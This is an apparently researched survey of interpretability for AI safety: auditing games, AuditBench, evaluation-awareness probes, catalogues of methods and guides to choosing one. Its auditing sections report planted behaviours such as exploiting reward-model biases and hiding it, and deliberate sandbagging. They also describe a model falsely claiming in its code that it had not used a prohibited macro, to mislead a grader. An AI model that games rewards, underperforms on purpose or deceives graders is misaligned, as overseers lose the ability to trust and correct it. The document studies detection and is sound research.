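An auditing game measures more directly whether white-box tools help. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. The result is encouraging for auditing but is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the teams' data included some of the documents and, as the DeepMind team points out, some successful approaches amounted to an elaborate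 text search. In a later game on sandbagging, by contrast, human auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so Anthropic repeated its game with agents in 2025. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the documents, but failed with one trained on data that didn't.

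Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same hidden objective using a natural language autoencoder trained only on general text. Agents that could use the autoencoder and talk to the model, but could not see the training data, sometimes identified the objective. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations from the autoencoder that described this as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on the same general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and did not reliably help.

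This is the clearest result so far in favour of an internal tool, but the researchers chose the layer because earlier work had found the relevant feature there. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tool also helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. When agents' searches were limited to the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

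### AuditBench and its simplest tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more behaviours in AuditBench. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B by several methods, producing 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. Whichever tool it had, the agent could also chat with the model, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's final ten guesses was right.

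Three of the tools are black-box methods for getting past the model's usual answers. Text completion removes the chat format so the model continues a plain document. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. For the "automated" versions, another model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran all of them.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate (%) |
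|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Automated text completion | 58.0 |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2 |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3 |

Plain text completion did much worse than the automated version partly because the agent never tried it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty vector did harm because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on them.

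White-box tools helped on some models trained on documents, but less than automated prompting did. On models given a stronger kind of training against confession, white-box tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Some individual results were better. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing particular laws, and chat alone revealed this in one of 16 runs. Adding SAE features raised that to eight, and adding activation oracles raised it to 14. But automated prefilling and automated text completion each reached 15, so even this success didn't require access to the activations.

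None of the white-box tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. User sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the model kept generating users who worked at Anthropic. This suggests a weakness in the benchmark. Text completion and user sampling may work well partly because they reproduce the material used to plant the behaviour, and a behaviour that arose by accident might leave no such trace. Planted behaviours may also be easier for white-box tools to detect, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations.

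Results on the hardest models are the most relevant to auditing a model that hides its aims well. These models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on them, and nine of 12 did worse. Black-box tools therefore have the better record on AuditBench, but neither they nor white-box tools have been shown to uncover a well-concealed behaviour.

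*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when black-box audits succeed. An agent had to find biases that researchers had planted in a set of models, and its success without white-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often each model put its bias into words. The agent could also use white-box tools, but each request used up two turns. This is a fair comparison because anyone with access to activations can also talk to the model and read its reasoning, so an internal tool should be judged by whether what it adds to those methods justifies the turns it uses.

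### When written reasoning tells less

The case for black-box methods is strongest when models write out the reasoning behind their actions, but there are signs that they are doing so less completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

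A model's ability to solve problems silently makes a harmless chain of thought weaker evidence that it has no harmful plan, because it can follow a plan without writing it down, though the ability doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a possible example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, a type of programming shortcut. The model used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output contained no reason for this, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

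This affects the choice of method gradually. Reading the chain of thought is still a sensible first step when it contains an explanation that researchers can test with a prompt, as with Gemini's shutdown script. When it contains no explanation, or when the question is whether the model is concealing something, researchers should no longer treat the absence of evidence in the chain of thought as conclusive.

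### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Google DeepMind's team and Anthropic's team have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks, for partly different reasons.

The DeepMind team's December 2025 argument is mainly about how to tell whether research is making progress. The team recommends judging work by practical tasks rather than by measures such as reconstruction, and starting with the methods that need the fewest resources, including prompting and reading the chain of thought. Researchers should normally reconsider a direction that shows no promise after about two weeks. The team also warns against trusting any practical task too much, since a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score well on a benchmark and fail on real deception.

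Another of their reasons is that partial understanding has already proved useful, as with Sonnet 4.5, while nearly complete understanding still seems far off. They also think very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, which favours work that can help in time.

Lindsey justifies Anthropic's December 2026 change more by immediate need. The team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Developers also need to catch this behaviour as it happens and to predict how training will change a model. White-box monitoring has become more urgent because written reasoning now reveals less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

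The two teams agree on practical goals but emphasise different methods. DeepMind advises using whatever works and turning to internal methods when simpler ones fail. Anthropic is investing in internal methods partly because it expects the simpler ones to fail more often. Anthropic's evidence supports developing internal methods now, but the AuditBench results are a reason to keep comparing them with good prompting.

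The ambitious programme aims to explain completely how a network works. A 2021 passage quoted by testingthewaters compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Such an explanation might reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, and perhaps help researchers predict problems in models that don't exist yet. Only a nearly complete explanation could support the claim that a model has no hidden goal, because an audit that finds nothing may have missed a goal that other auditors or tools would find.

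Supporters also object to the way the pragmatic approach measures success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside while competing with black-box methods that skip it, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. It faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and because the statement may be invented. Others point out that Newton or Darwin could hardly have named the practical use of their theories in advance, and that asking researchers to do so may steer them away from the most important discoveries.

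The DeepMind team accepts that open-ended research may produce the largest breakthroughs and doesn't want it to stop, but claims that too many researchers already prefer such work. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has identified something important and missed something else. Its Predictive Concept Decoders compress an activation into a few learned concepts, then answer questions about it. Researchers can see which concepts an answer drew on, which partly addresses the complaint about tracing.

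The objection about baselines is partly right. A benchmark of behaviours that prompting can find will always favour prompting, and the strongest reason to look inside a model is to find behaviours that prompting can't. But an internal method still has to succeed on such a case to be worth the effort, and so far the best example is one hidden objective in one model. The ambitious programme is even harder to justify, because its main benefit depends on a nearly complete account, and nobody has one for a large language model. For someone who needs an answer about a particular model this year, the only internal evidence available comes from partial methods with independent checks.

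## How are catalogues of interpretability methods organised and used?

A catalogue collects methods, papers or software in one place, so researchers can find candidates without searching the whole literature. Researchers were already publishing several hundred papers a year on explainable AI, the wider field that includes interpretability, when Speith (2022) wrote *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. Some catalogues are pages of links maintained by one volunteer, while others are long peer-reviewed surveys.

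### What an entry holds

An "awesome list" is a page of links on the code-sharing site GitHub. One of the larger lists on interpretability, *awesome-interpretability-in-large-language-models*, had 239 resources in eight categories and 401 stars (roughly, bookmarks by GitHub users) in June 2026. Its entries for papers typically give only a title and where the work appeared. Software entries can include more. For example, in a 2024 copy on the index site Ecosyste.ms, nnsight, a library for reading and changing activations, has links to its documentation, a tutorial and the paper. Another list, *awesome-llm-interpretability*, adds a one-line description to most entries.

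Annotated reading lists cover less than other catalogues but explain it in more detail. The best-known is *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, written by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2024. A typical entry gives a paper's main ideas, the parts to read closely, the parts to skip, and any criticisms or follow-up work. For one early paper on transformer circuits, Nanda recommends the account of the residual stream and advises readers to skip the eigenvalues, which he says have the "worst effort per unit insight". He also recommends the write-up of a project in which he and colleagues tried and failed to work out how MLP layers store facts, because it rules out some simple explanations.

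Surveys are meant to cover a field systematically. In 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described the most accessible introductions as "scattered in a blog or list format" and presented itself as the first comprehensive treatment. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) had already covered much of the same material under the name "inner interpretability". A newcomer who searched for only one of the two names could easily miss the other survey.

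Software libraries publish indexes of the methods they implement. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* has 19 rows, mostly for feature attribution methods that run on models built with PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. Its columns include the models that a method works on, its memory use, the number of passes through the model, and whether it needs a baseline. With the matrix's formulas, a researcher can estimate the cost of scoring the nine tokens of the Space Needle prompt:

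| Method | Inputs passed through the model | For nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | examples | 1 |
| Feature ablation | examples × features | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | steps × examples | 50, with 50 steps |
| Shapley value sampling | examples × features × samples | 225, with 25 samples |
| Shapley value | examples × features × features! | 3,265,920 |

The last figure is far above the 512 runs that exact Shapley values require, because the formula counts every step of all 362,880 possible orders, even though these repeatedly reach the same subsets. The compute estimates in a library's index therefore apply to one implementation, and another may need much less compute. The matrix also has no column for accuracy or faithfulness. Its row on guided backpropagation describes the calculation but omits that the method's maps can stay the same when the network's weights are random.

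TDHook's *Methods* page is much shorter. It lists six methods, including integrated gradients, linear probing and steering vectors, each with one sentence and a link to a runnable code notebook. One aim of the library, according to the paper *TDHook* (2025), is to be easy for non-experts to use.

### Ways of ordering the entries

| Order | Example | Suits a reader who |
|---|---|---|
| By technique | Nanda's sections on SAEs and activation patching | knows a method's name and wants its main papers |
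| By internal object | Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, which separate scores for inputs, layers and neurons | has already chosen what to examine |
| By task | The chapter on applications in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* | has a practical goal, such as reducing bias |
| By software | TDHook's index | wants code that runs today |
| By property of the explanation | Methods that explain one prediction or a whole model | knows what the explanation has to cover |
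| By kind of resource | *awesome-llm-interpretability*, with headings for tools, papers, articles and groups | wants a tool or an introduction, whatever the method |

Ordering a catalogue by technique or by task makes different searches harder. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses gender to predict people's professions. Probing, concept erasure, attribution and circuit analysis can all help, so a catalogue ordered by technique would spread the relevant papers across at least four headings. A catalogue ordered by task would put them together, but someone comparing types of probe would then have to look under every task.

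Inconsistent naming is a problem however a catalogue is organised. Nanda complains that activation patching is also called causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions, causal tracing and resample ablation. Some authors use these terms for slightly different experiments, which makes it harder to see how the methods overlap.

### Why taxonomies conflict

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that sort explanation methods into categories. Most of them share three distinctions. They separate models that are understandable by design from explanations of models that are already trained, methods for any model from methods for one type of model, and explanations of a single prediction from explanations of a whole model. Beyond that, the papers follow four approaches:

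- Some classify a method by how it works, for example by altering the input or by using gradients.
- Some classify it by what it produces, such as importance scores, a simpler substitute model (a surrogate) or typical examples.
- Some describe it on several separate dimensions, which include the three distinctions above and sometimes the format of the output.
- Some mix these criteria in a single set of categories.

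Speith recommends the first approach for people who develop methods, the second for people choosing one for an application, and the third for those who want a solid overview. The mixed approach covers many methods and suits newcomers, but it can mislead them because it typically lists "visual explanation" and "local explanation" as if they were alternatives, although a heatmap for one image is both.

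The same method can end up in quite different places:

| Method | What it does | Conflicting categories |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input | Surrogate model; feature importance |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline and the input | Gradient-based; perturbation-based |
| DeepLIFT | Traces differences in activations back to differences from a baseline input | Perturbation-based; based on the model's structure |
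| Counterfactual explanations | Finds a change to the input that would change the output | Local explanation; example-based explanation |
| TCAV | Measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters for a class | Concept model; meta-explanation, which combines other explanations |

Two of the taxonomies disagree about whether integrated gradients or DeepLIFT is perturbation-based. One counts only integrated gradients, and the other counts only DeepLIFT. Both labels for integrated gradients are defensible, because it calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs. LIME also fits two labels, because it builds a surrogate model and then uses that model's weights as importance scores. Much of the conflict therefore comes from giving a method one label when two are correct.

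Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that classifies methods along separate dimensions and allows several values on the same dimension. LIME would then be classified as a method that applies to any type of trained model, explains one prediction, works by altering inputs, and produces both a surrogate model and importance scores. The second is a database that applies this taxonomy to as many methods as possible and lets users search and sort them. An earlier proposal for "explainability fact sheets", with more than 30 dimensions per method, is a partial step towards such a database. The third is a decision tree that starts from the user's needs. An early question might be whether the system already exists or could still be designed to be understandable. Several branches could lead to the same method, and there could be separate trees for high-stakes uses or for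 people outside computer science.

Allowing several labels would resolve most of the conflicts in the table. It wouldn't show which method works best, and Speith did not test the remedies on users. Speith suggests fidelity, another word for faithfulness, as an extra dimension. But a fixed label for faithfulness would be hard to justify, because a method's score can change with the model, the task and the test. Guided backpropagation, for example, did badly on one faithfulness test and well on another. A database would need to store each result with the conditions of its test.

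### *Locate, Steer, and Improve* as a catalogue

The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues has several features of such a database, though it covers only language models. It defines the internal objects a method can work on, including token vectors, attention heads, neurons and SAE features. It also describes six families of methods for locating a behaviour and three for changing it. The entry for each family includes a formula, the objects the methods apply to, and their advantages and limitations. Another chapter sorts applications into eight scenarios, such as safety, multilingual ability and efficient training.

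The entry on magnitude analysis shows the format. This is the simplest way to locate something, which is to rank objects by size:

$$s_j = \lVert o_j \rVert$$

Here $o_j$ is an object such as a row of weights or a neuron's activations, and $s_j$ is its score. The entry's examples include neurons that are most active on text in a particular style, and SAE features that are most active when a model writes words like "Wait" while reasoning. Researchers can also compare the residual stream before and after a layer, since a layer that barely changes it may be redundant. The method requires no training or gradients. Its main limitation is that size doesn't establish importance. Suppose one neuron has an average response of 6, and each unit of response adds 0.1 to the logit for "Seattle". Another has an average response of 2, and each unit adds 1. The first neuron is three times as active, but it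 adds 0.6 to the logit while the second adds 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend magnitude analysis for a first screening.

The survey's categories also overlap, but the survey explains where. It classifies the same operation, setting a neuron to zero, as "causal attribution" when the aim is to find out what the neuron does and as "amplitude manipulation" when the aim is to change the model's behaviour.

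Zhang and colleagues also tag more than 200 papers with the methods each one uses to locate and to change a behaviour. A reader can use the tags to find working combinations. For example, LANDeRMT finds the layers and neurons most relevant to a pair of languages, then fine-tunes only those neurons to improve translation. The tags cover only combinations that researchers have tried, so a reader can't use them to judge how well an untried one would work.

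The survey's comparison of methods is easy to use, but its ratings are single words, such as "low" or "strong". It rates the side effects of targeted changes to a model's weights as low and the resources they require as high. But in the tests of 3,000 edits, MEMIT badly damaged the model's general knowledge, while CrispEdit preserved it and took only minutes. Both methods fit the survey's definition of a targeted change, so neither rating describes the category well. Similarly, the survey rates the causal evidence from circuit discovery as strong, which is true of the interventions used to check a circuit but less true of an unchecked circuit, which depends heavily on the discovery method.

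The survey appeared in the peer-reviewed *Findings of ACL 2026* and links to a separate online list of the papers. Zhang and colleagues have promised to keep the survey up to date. If they do, it will combine the detail of a survey with the main advantage of an awesome list, that maintainers can add an entry at any time.

### One list in 2025 and 2026

A list that changes can also serve as a rough record of the field. The GitHub user wassname maintains one called *awesome-interpretability*. In mid-2025 it had about 45 main links under four headings, as a copy in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-interpretability* shows:

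- Mechanistic interpretability libraries (11 links)
- Explainability, counterfactuals and probing (14)
- Structured output (16)
- See more (4)

The list's largest group contained tools that force a language model to write in a fixed format, such as a valid data file, which has nothing to do with interpretability. The list's strength was its short practical notes, which described one library as "light, simple, and well loved" and another as "promising but abandoned". They also identified libraries that didn't work directly with models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

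The list had grown to 152 resources in 18 categories by its 2026 version, Context Awesome's *awesome-interpretability*. Structured output was still included, but as "adjacent tooling". Several new categories match developments of the past two years.

"Natural-language interpretation" is now a separate category. It covers the growing number of tools that describe activations in words, including LatentQA (2024), *Activation Oracles* (2025) and the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic published in May 2026. "Model organisms" are models with deliberately planted behaviours, like those in AuditBench. Under "Evaluate interpretations and interventions", the testing of methods is given the same status as the methods themselves. "Agent auditing and evaluation infrastructure" reflects both the use of AI agents as auditors and the need to audit agents.

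The 2025 list mostly grouped its entries by software, whereas many of the 2026 categories are based on what a researcher might want to do, such as inspecting a model, steering it or forming hypotheses about causes. The 2026 list also includes essays under "Perspectives", including arguments about monitoring chains of thought and controlling powerful AI. These changes suggest that the field now has more kinds of method, more concern about whether they work, and closer ties to AI safety.

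This is weak evidence, however, because one person chose the headings and the list had only 19 stars. A new heading may also appear long after the work it describes. Nanda's 2024 list already treated SAEs as one of the field's main areas of research, but the 2025 version of wassname's list had no heading for them, and "Sparse feature tooling" appeared only in the later version. Copies of a list can also be out of date, so the original on GitHub is a more reliable source for the current version. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms still showed the 2025 headings in a copy labelled as three days old, so either the copy was out of date or wassname reorganised the list afterwards.

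### Finding candidates, and feeding AI agents

Catalogues are most useful at the start of a project. A researcher who knows only about probes can learn from a survey that gradient methods or the logit lens might also suit the question, then use an awesome list to find software. Practical notes, such as a remark that a library is no longer maintained, could save the researcher days of work.

AI agents are a newer audience for these catalogues. Context Awesome gives them access to more than 8,500 awesome lists on all subjects. An agent searches for relevant sections and then retrieves entries up to a length limit. The service presents the entries as vetted by the community, but they can be no better than the original list. An agent can learn from a title and a venue that a method exists, but not what access the method requires or when it fails. Entries like those of Zhang and colleagues would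 give the agent more information to reason with.

Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes an agent that would choose methods by testing them on the model. If a doctor pointed out a mistaken assumption in a medical model, the agent would look for the features or circuits responsible and try several ways of correcting them in parallel. It would run benchmarks to predict the side effects of each correction and select the one that did least damage. Barez argues that no single interpretability or editing method is best, since different corrections need different tools. The system is only a research proposal, but fresh tests are a sensible way to find out which of the candidates from a catalogue works on a particular model.

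### Where catalogues mislead

Links in a catalogue can stop working over time. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) checked the links to code and data in software engineering papers from 2017 to 2022. Overall, 9.4% were dead, and the share rose with the paper's age, from 4.8% for 2022 to 29.8% for 2017. Among GitHub links, 6.4% were dead, compared with 11.8% of links to personal homepages. Interpretability lists link to many GitHub projects, so dead links are probably a modest problem for recent entries.

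Outdated advice is harder to notice than a broken link. In the 2024 list, Nanda called SAEs one of the most promising tools in the field and warned that best practice would probably change substantially within a year or two. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research. Much of the list is still sound, including the advice that people who want to steer a model probably don't need an SAE. But a reader who took its enthusiasm for SAEs as current would start with the wrong method for many tasks.

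Selecting papers by popularity makes a catalogue more outdated. The list *awesome_deep_learning_interpretability* covers highly cited papers and papers from leading conferences, and its maintainer also provides a version sorted by citations. Citations take years to accumulate, so this order favours older methods even when later work has replaced them. In a copy of the list from June 2024, the last update is dated November 2023.

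Most lists consist of methods and the papers that introduced them, so negative results are easy to leave out. *Activation Oracles* reports that its tools did very well on tasks such as uncovering secret knowledge in a fine-tuned model. A later post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes applying them to a range of safety tasks and reaches the less favourable conclusion stated in its title. A list with only the original paper would be one-sided. Corrections can also be lost, because an entry with only a title and venue has no place to record, for instance, the bug that had inflated one deception probe's results.

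Some catalogue entries are wrong. In *awesome-llm-interpretability*, the description of a paper on Python docstrings is about the scaling of neural networks, and evidently belongs to a different paper. Captum's matrix gives DeepLIFT's type as "Application", which is the heading of the next column. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes absorption in SAEs as broad features suppressing specific ones, but usually a specific feature, such as "snake", suppresses a broad one, such as "starts with S". So an unusual claim in a catalogue is worth checking against the original paper.

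Finally, most catalogues contain no scores that compare methods on the same task, which researchers have to look for on benchmark leaderboards.

### How much do people use them?

There appears to be little published research on how people use these catalogues or whether the catalogues help them choose better methods. GitHub stars are the easiest figure to find, but they show only that someone wanted to mark a page. They are also a poor guide to quality, since wassname's list has 19 stars but more informative notes than some lists with hundreds. The Context Awesome project had 54 stars in June 2026, which suggests some interest but doesn't show how often agents consult it.

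People who maintain catalogues rely on each other's, which is the clearest sign that catalogues are used. *awesome-interpretability-in-large-language-models* links to Nanda's reading list, and wassname credits an earlier list as the inspiration for *awesome-interpretability*. Researchers could test the use of catalogues directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give two groups the same question about a model, let only one group use a catalogue, and compare the methods they chose and how well those methods answered the question.

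## How does a researcher get from a question to a method?

Several surveys advise readers on how to choose a method, but they organise their advice in different ways. Barez and colleagues sort methods by safety application, such as monitoring a deployed model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) offers beginners a roadmap organised by research question. Mueller and colleagues start from the goal, which may be to explain a behaviour, test a hypothesis about how the model works, or find a place to edit.

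### What the published guides recommend

| What the researcher wants | Barez and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect a known property | Probes, SAE features or circuits | A probe or Patchscopes | A probe, or DAS if matched prompts exist |
| To discover unexpected properties | Tests of outputs, probes, automated audits | The logit lens, neurons or SAE features | SAE features |
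| To explain how the model does something | Altered prompts, circuits, activation patching | A circuit, for a task the model does well | SAE features with the largest effects |
| To correct a fact | Knowledge editing or concept erasure | – | A search over layers, then ROME or MEMIT |

The three guides come closest to agreeing on methods for studying known properties, where they all include probes. Rai and colleagues note that Patchscopes needs a prompt that makes the model output the property, which is hard to write for abstract properties. They also warn that the logit lens shows only what a model is about to output. For example, when a model completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food", the lens is unlikely to show that the model has recognised French.

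When a researcher doesn't know in advance which properties to look for, Mueller and colleagues prefer SAE features. They consider neurons and attention heads a poor starting point unless compute is scarce. They finished their survey in 2025, before most of the evidence in favour of neurons appeared, so this part of their advice is now doubtful for open models.

Researchers disagree more clearly about whether to study wrong answers. Rai and colleagues advise studying only tasks that the model performs well, because poor performance suggests that the model has no reliable mechanism to find. Mueller and colleagues include wrong answers. They would look for unexpected features to predict when a model will fail, but to repair particular mistakes they would search the layers and then edit. Zhang and colleagues also advise locating before editing, although tests of editing have found that a fact's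 location is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

Barez and colleagues focus most on whether a researcher needs to look inside the network at all. They reserve mechanistic analysis for four purposes: finding intentions that outputs hide, explaining how a behaviour arises, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees about untested inputs. Verifying absence is hard to reconcile with their warning about partial coverage. If an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation, a deception circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend a narrower claim, such as that no deception circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

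### An ordered procedure

The guides fit together better as stages of one procedure than as rival answers:

1. Write down the claim. "The activations differ between tests and ordinary use" needs only a probe. "The model behaves differently because it suspects a test" needs an intervention.
2. Check whether outputs can settle it, using altered prompts, follow-up questions and any written reasoning.
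3. List the available access (outputs, probabilities, activations or weights) and data (labels, or pairs of prompts that differ in one detail).
4. Choose the unit. Layers are enough for a question about location, while a question about content usually needs neurons, directions or learned features.
5. Screen the candidates with a method that scores many of them at once.
6. Confirm the best candidates by intervention, on prompts that played no part in the screening.
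7. Compare the result with a simple baseline, such as a word-counting classifier, random components or a plain instruction.
8. Stop when the evidence supports the claim, or when the baseline does as well. It helps to set this threshold before starting.

The saving from screening with gradients is easy to estimate. Suppose a researcher has $p$ pairs of prompts, screens with attribution patching (three passes per pair), and then patches the $k$ best units and $k$ random ones separately:

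$$\text{passes} = p\,(3 + 2k)$$

With 20 pairs and 20 candidates, this comes to 860. Patching each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons on the same pairs would take almost 9 million.

The random units also help estimate how many neurons with real effects the screen may have missed. If one of the 20 has a real effect, roughly 5% of the discarded neurons, or about 22,000, may have one too. Even if none of the 20 does, the true share could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A short list from a screen is therefore poor evidence that no other units matter, even when it is good evidence about the units on it.

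The replacement value can also change between the two stages. Mueller and colleagues explain that setting units to zero or to their average finds any unit that affects the output, whether or not it is relevant to the behavior being studied. In a study of subject-verb agreement, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make "is" less likely, even though the neuron has nothing to do with grammar. Using a value from a matched prompt, such as "The keys" in place of "The key", isolates the intended contrast but misses units that respond to other parts of the task. Broad ablation is therefore reasonable for screening, but matched prompts are better for confirmation.

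### Does the model suspect a test?

A company may want to know when its deployed model treats a real conversation as a test. The model's outputs probably won't be enough to tell. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and sampled three answers to each. Another language model judged that at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test. The models may have rarely treated the prompts as a test, or they may have done so without mentioning it, and the answers alone can't show which.

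Labels are a problem too, since they can record only whether a prompt came from a test, not what the model believed.

Circuit analysis takes too much work per conversation. SAE features have no obvious advantage over a probe when labelled prompts are available. A natural language autoencoder is better suited to examining a few suspicious conversations closely. Of these methods, only a probe can easily check all the traffic.

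Heidari and colleagues built a difference-of-means probe from 16 pairs of prompts contrasting phrases such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At the best layer, the probe separated real chats from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but at some layers it did worse than guessing. An AUROC only a little above 0.7 would be too low for a monitor, and choosing the best layer makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

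The baseline matters especially here because benchmark prompts look different from ordinary requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers that use only a prompt's length or its special tokens. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses a more demanding test, rewriting ordinary requests in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. A standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on examples in which format and purpose varied separately reduced this to 7.2%. But neither probe flagged prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety testing. The company would need training data that varies format and purpose separately and includes examples of the tests that concern it most.

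It would also need to choose a threshold that suits rare events. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the threshold with the highest value of Youden's $J$:

$$J = r - f$$

where $r$ is the share of positives caught and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that one threshold catches 90% with 10% false alarms ($J = 0.80$), and another catches 60% with 0.5% ($J = 0.595$). Youden's $J$ favours the first. But if the model suspects a test in one conversation out of 100, only 8% of the first threshold's alarms would be right, compared with 55% of the second's.

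As a confirming test, Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models along the probe's direction, which raised the average score for expressed awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. But the direction came partly from the words "AI evaluator", so adding it may only have introduced the concept of evaluation. On unsteered answers, the probe's score correlated with expressed awareness at below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it did no better than a random direction. A stronger test would subtract the direction during a safety test and check whether the model behaves differently, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

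Fitting the probe takes 32 forward passes, and calibrating and testing it at the scale of this study takes about 2,400 more. Steering needs far more computation because the model has to write whole answers. A modest trial with 200 prompts, three strengths and two layers requires 1,200 answers. Once deployed, the probe needs no extra model runs. If a classifier based on wording does equally well on the rewritten prompts, the company can use that instead.

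### Why did the model give this wrong answer?

Suppose a model completes "Anna moved from Seattle to Boston and now lives in" with "Seattle". The researcher should first compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two cities, or sample the answer 20 times. If "Boston" is more probable or appears in most of the samples, the error may just be an unlucky sample.

If the error persists, the next step is to vary the prompt. Twenty versions with other names, cities and verbs might show that the model tends to choose whichever city comes first. That explanation is enough for many purposes. Feature attribution adds little, because the prompt is short enough for a researcher to change each part easily. A probe might show that both cities are present in the activations, but not why the model chose one of them. Training an SAE or mapping a full circuit would take too much work for a single error.

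If the model failed on most sentences of this kind, the advice to study only what a model does well would rule out this case. An isolated error is more promising because the researcher can compare it with a nearly identical success. Suppose that replacing "moved" with "relocated" makes the model produce the correct answer, "Boston". If each verb is a single token, the two prompts line up token by token, and the researcher can patch activations from the successful run into the failed one.

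The prompt has about ten tokens, so patching the residual stream at every token and layer of a 28-layer model takes about 280 passes. This shows where the change of verb begins to affect the choice of city. If the researcher also wants to know which heads are involved, screening the heads, then patching 20 candidates and 20 random ones on 20 similar failures, takes 860 more passes. With the initial samples and rewordings, the total is about 1,200 runs.

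To confirm the finding, the researcher patches the chosen heads on failures that weren't part of the search. This should restore the right answer more often than patching random heads does. The researcher has to include failures from the start, because a circuit that reproduces a model's right answers may not reproduce its mistakes.

The baseline is the simplest rule that fits the results of the rewordings, such as "the model fails after 'moved'". If the internal account predicts no new failures that this rule misses, the researcher has learned where the error occurs but little of practical use, and further work on the circuit is hard to justify.

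### How should one outdated fact be corrected?

Suppose a model names a company's former chief executive as the current one. The researcher's claim concerns only the model's answers, so there is no need to find where the model stores the fact. The simplest method to try is stating the current name in the prompt, which also serves as the baseline for the other methods.

Barez and colleagues include concept erasure among the methods for outdated knowledge, but erasure removes information without supplying the new name. A steering vector would also push unrelated answers towards that name. Causal tracing is unnecessary. That leaves ROME for a single fact, or constrained fine-tuning such as CrispEdit.

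A fair comparison could use 100 questions, including reworded, reversed and negated ones. Some should be about the former chief executive, who did once hold the job, and some about similar companies. Putting them to the original, prompted and edited models takes 300 runs. Testing the model on 500 general questions before and after the edit takes another 1,000. ROME needs about 50 runs to find the key, plus a short optimisation. The total is about 1,400 runs, nearly all of them for testing.

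If the prompted model passes, the researcher can stop. Barez and colleagues warn that models can become worse at following instructions over a long conversation, so the researcher should ask some of the questions after many other messages. An edit is worth trying if the instruction fails late in a conversation, or if other people will run the model without the prompt. The researcher then confirms the result by judging the quality of the complete answers.

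### Closed weights, large models and long reasoning

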